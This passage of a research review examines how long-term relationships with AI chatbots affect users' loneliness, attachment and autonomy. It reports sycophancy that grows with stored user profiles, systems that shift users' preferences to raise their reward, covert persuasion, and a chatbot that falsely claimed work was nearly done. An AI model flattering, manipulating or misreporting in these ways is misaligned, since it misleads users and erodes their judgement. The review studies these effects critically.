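The largest experiment of the first kind is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, who paid their 2,028 participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses, for the weekday conversations. They randomly assigned the model's warmth, on the five-step scale from −1 to +1, its access to earlier chats, and the topic, which was either the participant's own health, career and relationships or UK policy. This gave 20 combinations of about 100 people each. The comparison group of 1,506 people had only one session.

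The table compares people who had a warm model (a setting above 0) with those who had a distant one (below 0). Ratings are out of 100. The researchers measured mood only around conversations on personal topics.

| Rating | Warm minus distant, average over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
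| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week, faster with warm models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week, faster with warm models |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell by 0.12 a session with warm models |

With each session, people found the warm models 0.17 points less engaging and the distant ones 0.19 points more engaging. At that rate, the warm models' 11-point advantage shrinks by nearly 7 points between the first session and the twentieth. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy the warmer one a month later.

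Wanting, by contrast, increased. Separation distress, the sadness at the end of each week, rose, and people who had talked to a warm model ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

Falling enjoyment and growing attachment can be healthy, as in long marriages, which often lose their early excitement while the couple become closer. But Kirk and colleagues point out that people here also felt less understood by the system as they grew more attached to it.

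One weakness in the evidence on separation distress is that most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. They had rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" every Friday, but on the last Friday the conversations were finished for good, so part of the increase may be ordinary sadness at an ending. Distress at an ending also doesn't show that the relationship was doing someone good. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that anxiety and stress rose in Reddit communities when companies changed or withdrew AI companions, which is consistent with both explanations of why people stay.

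### The strength that people liked best

Liking and attachment both peaked at a setting of +0.5 and were lower for the warmest model. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They suggest that displays of emotion and claims to have lived a life put people off when they go beyond what people expect of a machine.

A developer who tuned a chatbot's warmth only to please users would end up at about the same setting as one who wanted to make them attached. The researchers placed other companies' models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.3, already close to the peak.

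The trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. In tests without human participants, the model's average score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial's settings were all less extreme, but people who found the warm models engaging may partly have enjoyed being agreed with.

### One more person in 23

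Averages can hide large differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated separate trend lines for each participant's liking (ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was) and wanting (separation distress) over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit what the researchers call a dependency profile. To estimate how much of this was due to the kind of AI, they used a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm:

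$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with exposure} - \text{risk without it}}$$

If 5% of patients get a headache on a drug and 3% get one on a placebo, the number needed to harm is 1/(0.05 − 0.03), or 50. Doctors would expect one extra headache for every 50 people who take the drug.

The number was 23 for warm models compared with distant ones. Together with the researchers' odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm model fit the profile, compared with about 21% of those with a distant one. The number was also 23 for personal conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm model and personal conversations compared with those who had neither, which implies that about 27% and 18% fit the profile, respectively. This last comparison is the closest to how people use AI companions.

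"Harm" is a strong word for what these people experienced, because the researchers sorted them only by the direction of the two lines. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who was miserable without the chatbot. Nearly a fifth of the people who discussed policy with a distant model also fit the profile, so warmth and personal talk can't account for most of the cases. But the extra cases come from a randomised comparison. If the rate of one extra case per 11 users held for an app with ten million users, about 900,000 of them would fit the profile because of how the app behaves.

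### No better off after a month

The participants' lives didn't measurably improve. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with other people). Emotional health was the same with warm and distant models, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error ±0.05). Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, also not significant. The trial was large enough to detect even a small benefit. By comparison, the short experiments on loneliness found relief of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations straight after a chat.

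Memory made no difference to health or liking. It moved people's view of the model from "tool" towards "friend" by 3 points out of 100, but warmth moved it by 14.

Unexpectedly, talking about their own lives for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations, although the personal conversations were more appealing at first. The personal conversations may have done harm, or they may have had no effect while the policy conversations helped.

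Comparison with the single-session group suggests the second explanation. People who discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than that group, and people who discussed their own lives had about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the personal conversations as more a missed opportunity than a harm. But the comparison was not randomized, and people who sign up for 21 sessions may have more settled routines than people who sign up for one.

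This comparison is also the trial's only evidence on whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one, because the randomised results compare kinds of AI with each other. The 21 sessions of five to ten minutes added up to at most three and a half hours over a month, which left plenty of time for friends. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who chat for two hours every night.

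### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who chose their own chatbots and how much to use them. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of these users again. They measured how much chatting had become part of users' everyday lives (interaction intensity), whether users turned to chatbots for companionship, and how much they confided in the chatbots.

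Of the 439, 331 were still using chatbots and 108 had stopped. Higher intensity at the start predicted staying, with an odds ratio of 1.95 for each one-unit increase. For example, if one user had a 75% chance of staying (odds of 3 to 1), a user one unit higher on the intensity measure but otherwise alike would have a predicted chance of 85% (odds of 5.85 to 1).

Using chatbots for companionship did not predict staying (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no difference), and neither did confiding in the chatbot. If people stayed because they valued the company, those who came for company should have been more likely to stay. But the link between intensity of use and staying doesn't establish that people stayed out of habit, since people who enjoy chatbots would also use them often and keep using them.

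A year later, people who had chatted intensively at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship, and to confide in them more, than others who had started with the same levels of both. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

Engagement that lasted went with lower well-being, which Zhang and colleagues measured with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. Their explanation is social displacement, in which time with a machine takes the place of time with people. The analysis multiplies two links. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense at the follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. A user who spent one standard deviation more time with people had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The indirect effect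 is the product:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

The results for companionship and confiding were almost the same. A second set of indirect effects, from engagement at the start through engagement a year later to well-being, were between −0.02 and −0.03.

These effects are too small for any user to notice. Answers to "I am satisfied with my life" had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a change of 0.02 standard deviations would move a person's answer by less than 0.04 of a point. A small average can hide larger effects on a few people, but the study doesn't identify who they would be.

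The direction of cause is also unclear. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the questions about current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who lost a job between the surveys might stop seeing colleagues, feel worse, and chat more as a result. In the data, that person would look the same as someone who saw less of their friends because of chatting. The analysis controls for how people felt a year earlier, but not for what happened to them in between. Engagement at the start also had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for engagement at the second survey.

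Finally, 63% of the original group didn't answer the second survey. Most of them had left the website Zhang and colleagues recruited from, rather than refusing to take part. But heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to answer. The researchers corrected for the differences of this kind that they had measured, but no correction can make up for losing a group of contented heavy users, or desperate ones, who differed in ways the first survey didn't cover.

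### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined both kinds of evidence for ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to label signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, in more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode and on "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

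Even in this group, emotional use was rare. Among about 6,000 power users whose conversations were mostly in English, the majority showed most of the signs in under 1% of their conversations, while a small number showed them in more than half. Over three months, emotional conversations became less common or stayed at the same level for most people who had used the voice mode on at least 14 days, and became more common for a minority. In a survey of 4,076 users, only a minority of power users and of ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend. So for most people, using an assistant heavily for months doesn't seem to lead to attachment.

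The same team ran a 28-day trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

The first reports, in spring 2025, linked voice to less loneliness and less dependence after the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because voice may itself affect how long people use the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the trial, reports no significant effects of either voice or topic.

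People who chose to use the chatbot more, beyond the required minimum, were lonelier, had less contact with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total time spent using the chatbot, the heaviest users socialised less at the end of the month than at the beginning and had become more dependent. Fang and colleagues report that people who trusted the chatbot more, and found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it.

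This finding, which critics of AI companions often cite, is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Those who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with it, so loneliness may have driven the use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were both less lonely and less sociable by the end of the month, but either change might have happened anyway.

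In both large trials, the features that researchers assigned made little or no difference to well-being, but in the ChatGPT trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. This would happen if people who are already struggling turn to chatbots more, or if chatbots do harm only when people use them for far more than the few minutes a day that the researchers required.

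### Whether loneliness or the chatbot comes first

Repeated surveys can help establish the order of events. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people four times at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample was 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 answered all four surveys. In any one survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

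As noted earlier, people who used chatbots more later felt more emotionally isolated. People who felt more isolated in one survey also tended to use chatbots more by the next. If both links are causal, isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other.

The design deals with part of the problem in the Character.AI study, because the chatbot use came before the isolation it predicted. Folk and Dunn also asked about events that might explain both, such as moving house or a breakup. None of these led to more chatbot use, so they are a less likely explanation. But a slow decline, such as a friendship fading or a depression setting in, could raise chatbot use in March and isolation in July without one causing the other. The evidence that chatting leads to isolation also comes only from the single-question measure, not the broader one. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

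Experiments with a control group are better evidence, and so far they have found little effect either way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or to a control group. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships, though a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

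In another experiment, students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day became less lonely over time, but those who chatted with a supportive AI did not (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Chatting with the AI worked no better than writing in a journal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In the 15-minute experiment, by contrast, an AI relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. The results may differ because students who text each other every day soon stop being strangers.

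### How a chat can help every day and not over a year

In the same article, Dunn says chatbots are "like potato chips", which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace meals. The short experiments and the long studies can both be right because they measure different things. A 15-minute experiment measures the change from just before a chat to just after it, while a year-long study measures the level a person keeps returning to between chats. The two can move in opposite directions.

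Take an invented case. Ruth's loneliness stands at 40 out of 100, and each evening chat lowers it by 6 points until the next morning, which is about the relief that people got from Jessie. Left alone, her usual level would rise by 1 point a week, but each phone call with her sister or a friend lowers it by half a point. If she makes $c$ calls a week, her usual level $L$ changes from one week to the next according to

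$$L_{\text{next}} = L + 1 - 0.5\,c$$

With two calls a week, it stays at 40. The table shows where she would be after 26 weeks if the chats didn't affect her calls, replaced one each week, or prompted an extra one.

| Effect of the chats on her calls | Calls a week | Loneliness before a chat | Loneliness after a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 40 | 34 |
| Replace one call | 1 | 53 | 47 |
| Prompt one more call | 3 | 27 | 21 |

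A researcher who measured Ruth's loneliness before and after each chat would record the same six-point drop in every row, even though in the second row she is lonelier after a chat than she used to be before one. She would still have a sincere reason to come back, because the chat is the best part of a lonelier evening. If someone asked her whether it helped, she would say yes, which would be true of that evening.

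In the first row, the chats have no lasting effect, which is roughly what the trials found. The trials assigned so little chatting that it could hardly have replaced anyone's phone calls. The second row shows social displacement, and Ruth's 13 points are far more than the Character.AI study found for the average user. Probably few people give up half their calls for a chatbot.

The outcome in the third row can also happen. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, the Association for Psychological Science reports. Ruth's assistant could help her work out how to begin a call to her sister. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found that some users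 of companion chatbots gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated.

On this account, chatbots should pose the least risk to people who have little company to lose. Some research on older adults is consistent with this. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults* reviews 47 articles, in which 12 studies reported less loneliness or perceived isolation and 8 reported mixed or non-significant results. Many of the studies used robots, including robotic pets, so the findings may not apply to a chatbot on a phone.

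But Stanford researchers found the reverse among users of AI companions. People with few social ties who sought emotional support from a companion had lower well-being (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). This is again a correlation, and people with few friends may turn to an AI when they feel worst. To test whether companions lower well-being, researchers would have to offer one to a randomly chosen half of a group of isolated people and follow everyone for a year, counting their calls and visits with other people as well as their chats with the companion.

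## Whether a long relationship widens or narrows a user's choices

A chatbot can change how someone spends her time even if it doesn't change how lonely she is. Ruth's assistant might lead her to play in front of an audience, or to spend her evenings on something she never meant to take up. To judge whether such a change adds to her autonomy, it helps to divide autonomy into four parts: forming goals, seeing the options, choosing between them, and revising the goals later. A long relationship can help with one part while harming another.

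| Part of autonomy | How the assistant could widen Ruth's choices | How it could narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| Forming goals | It asks what she would like to be playing in a year | It rewards whatever keeps her chatting, until she wants that most |
| Seeing the options | It finds a singing group she had never heard of | It stops showing her anything except guitar lessons |
| Deciding | It explains how two teachers differ | It books one before she has compared them |
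| Revising | It asks in June whether her January goal still stands | It holds her to January's goal, or answers her goodbye by hinting at something she will miss |

### Plans, searches and explanations

People often fail to follow their own plans. Suppose Ruth decides on Sunday to practise on four evenings this week, but on Tuesday she is tired and opens a video app. A system that has stored her plan can remind her of it. The reminder puts some pressure on her that evening, but it is pressure to follow a plan she made herself.

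A system that knows its user can also reduce the work of searching. If 200 guitar teachers advertise in Ruth's city and it takes five minutes to read about each, she can consider 12 in an hour. If only 15 of the 200 are free on the evenings she is and within her budget, a random 12 will include about one of them. An assistant that knows her free evenings and budget can list those 15, so she spends the hour comparing teachers she could hire.

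Finally, an option is of little use to someone who can't judge it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent in Singapore whose son needed autism services. The parent had not known what to ask, and used a chatbot to learn enough to judge whether the clinicians were worth paying for.

That parent was one of 51 daily chatbot users the researchers studied in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, through video diaries and two-hour interviews in homes and offices. Participants most often described a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. They felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people, though fewer felt better able to deal with institutions.

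This feeling explained their continued use better than the chatbots' reliability did. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her make much larger changes in her life, including recognising that she was in a religious cult and leaving it.

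Beacock and colleagues accept that some participants may have felt more capable without becoming so. One participant got stuck revising work emails because she assumed the chatbot's version was always better than hers. Another worried that he was losing the ability to do sums in his head. The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives, so they may have needed the chatbot's help most or had the fewest other people to check it with. Google, which makes a chatbot, funded the study. The researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, so they may have missed people who stopped using a chatbot every day because they found it made them less capable.

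### Thirty evenings of video

The main argument that long relationships narrow users' choices is that a system can raise its score by changing what users value, as in the example of the lessons and chats that Ruth rated in January and June.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a cooking video is worth 0.6 to Ruth and a gossip video is worth 0.5. Each gossip video she watches makes the next one worth 0.04 more to her, until after ten of them gossip is worth 0.9 and stays there. Cooking stays at 0.6. An app shows her one video in each of 30 sessions. If it always shows cooking, the total is

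$$30 \times 0.6 = 18$$

If it always shows gossip, the first ten videos are worth 0.50, 0.54 and so on up to 0.86, and the other twenty are worth 0.9 each:

$$6.8 + 20 \times 0.9 = 24.8$$

By Ruth's original values, however, 30 gossip videos are worth 30 × 0.5 = 15, three less than the cooking.

A system that maximises the total over 30 sessions will therefore show Ruth gossip. It can change her without anyone intending it, simply by learning from other users' records that people who see gossip early get more out of the app later. A system that counted only today's session would show cooking every time. The total from gossip takes six sessions to match the total from cooking, so changing Ruth produces a higher total only if the system plans further ahead than that. Advocates of companion recommenders want systems to plan months ahead.

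### Which Ruth should the system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. Engineers usually give a system a fixed reward function, $R(s, a)$, which scores action $a$ in situation $s$. Carroll and colleagues make the score depend also on $\theta$, which stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change $\theta$. The system then maximises

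$$\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

and someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use. In Ruth's case, the answer determines what she watches.

| Whose values count | Cooking | Gossip | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's before the first session | 18 | 15 | Cooking |
| Ruth's at each session | 18 | 24.8 | Gossip |
| Ruth's after the last session | 18 | 27 | Gossip |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly count the user's values at each session, because a click reflects what someone wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings is closer to counting their values at the end, because they rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The researchers also prove a result for a simple case in which the user can change once and can't change back. If the average reward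 available after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that counts values at each moment will have an incentive to cause the change if it looks far enough ahead. For Ruth, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

Counting only Ruth's original values can go badly wrong, even though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became. This approach could also lock people into their old preferences. If Ruth had loved gossip when she joined the app, the system would try to revive her interest after she had tired of it.

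A short horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because it rewards clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and only a system with a longer horizon can account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The same numbers could describe guitar practice instead of gossip. A beginner enjoys practice slightly less than cooking videos at first, but loves it after ten sessions. Most people would call this learning and be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues also argue that a different story behind the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The dispute therefore depends on facts that the totals leave out, such as whether Ruth asked for the change, knew it was happening and could have stopped it.

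Her approval afterwards doesn't settle the question. In another of the paper's examples, a woman called Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find serious flaws in all of them. Some allow influence that people would object to. The most cautious objective permits a change only if every version of the user would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing, and in several examples the system can meet that condition only by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose values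 count.

### An assistant that takes a side

The gossip example assumes that repeated exposure changes people steadily. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar assumption about a political opinion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

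| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error on that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to raise the policy, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the policy.

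The covert chatbot rarely made its arguments, but that explains only part of its weak effect. Giving people the chatbot raised the share who heard at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points, so the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect of about 0.07 (0.034/0.51) on those who heard one. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it few, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

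The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test on the same platform, they directed people to discuss social media with a chatbot that defended it, and the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 over three weeks. The effect of an open conversation about basic income would probably have faded too, though not by enough to close a tenfold gap.

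Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have a large effect, which would make the persuasion easier to detect.

This is good evidence that a few weeks of familiarity don't turn passing remarks into strong influence. It is weaker evidence about Ruth, because a chatbot has few natural openings to discuss basic income, while she gives her assistant an opening every evening by asking what to do about her sister. A video feed exposes its user to possible influence with every recommendation. The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study.

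### Agreement that grows with memory

An assistant can narrow a user's options just by agreeing with what they say. If a user says that a quarrel was entirely her sister's fault and the assistant confirms it, she is less likely to think of apologising. Memory can make such sycophancy worse, because it gives the model more of the user's views to agree with.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations. A short profile of the user, like the ones chatbots keep as memory, increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Two of the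 models also explained political topics in a way closer to the user's views, but only when they could infer those views.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the question is open. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled 3,298 invented messages by whether the claim in each deserved agreement. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly. In Jain and colleagues' tests, however, two of the models became more agreeable even after long conversations unrelated to the user.

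The profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Inappropriate agreement was 2.4 points above its usual level when that conversation was unrelated, and 3.5 points above when it fitted the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, used invented users, so these figures compare models and designs but don't show how often real people get bad advice. The near-zero results for some models are encouraging because they show that an assistant can know a lot about someone without becoming much more agreeable.

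An assistant can also be sycophantic about what it remembers. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, checks whether a model confirms events it has no record of. If Ruth wrongly recalls that she and the assistant agreed in March that she should give up singing, and the assistant confirms this, it makes it harder for her to reconsider.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a friend

Friends and relatives are one of the main ways people hear about options they hadn't considered, including admitting they were wrong. Flattering assistants may draw users away from these friends and relatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one that lasted three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close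 friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice.

Repeated use seems to matter more here than memory. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice.

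At first, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised chatbots than from the impersonal one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems presumptuous when it knows too much too soon. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember in the first session, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off instead. On a later task, neither personalised chatbot led people to accept more impossible suggestions than the impersonal one. People who had used the chatbot with memory did accept more plausible suggestions, but accepting those is not clearly a mistake.

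After five days, people with the impersonal chatbot or the one with memory had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot used the questionnaire had not. The researchers think this is because drawing on a large file of facts makes a chatbot seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't establish how much of the change came from talking to one.

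### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how assistants affect people's judgement in practice, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Taking someone else's advice doesn't count as disempowerment, and losing a skill counts only if she needs it to understand reality accurately, make her own value judgements or act on her values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as rated by another copy of Claude.

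Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds were more common in the subjects that people discuss with a companion. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

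In one pattern, users repeatedly asked the chatbot for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged. Some later told the chatbot they regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". These users had let the chatbot decide for them and noticed only afterwards. The researchers found signs that people had done things they regretted or that didn't fit their values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that people had adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to tell the chatbot.

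Among conversations with potential for disempowerment, signs that it had happened were more common when users were strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, and a crisis may lead people both to become attached to an assistant and to make choices they regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained its assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the assistant changed or the people who gave ratings did.

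For privacy reasons, the researchers judged each conversation separately. They could see that a user asked for a script, but not whether she had written her own messages a year earlier. Their method therefore misses gradual losses of this kind, which critics of long relationships fear most.

### Designs that leave the choice with the user

An assistant could let its user see its memory, as with the readable profiles described earlier, but even a correct profile can encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile from the model when a question calls for correction or disagreement. Their experiment partly tests this, and models without the profile agreed inappropriately less often. Without any profile, the rate was 34% when the user's message suggested that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when it invited disagreement. Ruth might get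 better advice about her sister if she asked for the case against her view.

A second measure is to show what the assistant rejected. Along with its three recommended guitar teachers, it could mention that two cheaper ones teach only in the mornings, and Ruth might then decide to move her lesson. The extra information takes a few seconds to read and protects her from a filter that is out of date or that somebody has paid to influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 people choose a book through either a search engine or a chatbot, with a fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. Researchers could test the measure by adding a chatbot that lists the books it passed over and seeing whether fewer people choose a sponsored one.

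An agent that asks before acting leaves the decision to the user. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 papers and concluded that users should always be able to override an agent or adjust how much it does alone. One of the papers found that people trusted an agent less, and felt less in control, when it had more autonomy over morally significant decisions. But asking can interrupt the user, and the review also found that people tolerate non-urgent interruptions poorly. In a study of 30 people by Oh and colleagues, participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted work that the agent had prepared overnight, even if it needed correcting. As a compromise, Ruth's assistant could draft a practice plan while she sleeps and leave it for her to change in the morning.

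The hardest principle to apply is that a system should change as its user does. Zhu and colleagues recommend following people's behaviour rather than what they said at the start, because stated preferences often differ from behaviour and drift over time. This advice would make the problem with the gossip videos worse, because the app has already changed Ruth's behaviour and would be treating the result of its own influence as her wish. It would help to follow another of their principles and store a user's goals and values as well as her past actions. The app could then detect that Ruth came for cooking and now watches gossip, and ask her which she wants.

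Zhu and colleagues used their principles to review nine existing agents, but didn't test whether following them gives people more control over their choices. When a system asks users what they want to watch would probably matter a great deal. After two gossip videos, Ruth would still choose cooking, which is worth 0.6 to her, over gossip, which is worth 0.58. After 30, gossip would be worth 0.9 to her, and she would choose it over cooking.

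## What happens when the user or the company ends the relationship

Autonomy includes being able to stop using a system, and users lose more by ending a long-term relationship than by leaving a transactional matching service. If the shop where Ruth bought her guitar closes, she can buy strings elsewhere the same afternoon and loses little except her order history. If she leaves an assistant after two years, she loses a record of those years, a character she is fond of and part of her evening routine. The company can also end the relationship without her consent by changing the assistant or shutting it down.

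### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses or spends by changing supplier. Ruth's assistant has stored the fact that her hands are small, the chords she finds hard and the names of her family, and she would have to repeat all of this to a new one. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) compares this to social media, which people found hard to leave because their friends were there and their feeds were tailored to keep them coming back.

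Learned preferences are harder to replace, because Ruth can't dictate them. A video platform stores her taste as numbers its own model fitted to her viewing, which another platform's model can't use. She also has habits, such as opening the app after dinner. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, everyday use was what predicted whether people stayed with the app.

Finally, she would miss the character, although Hwang and colleagues' study suggests that some of this attachment may move with her.

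In money terms, switching is worthwhile when

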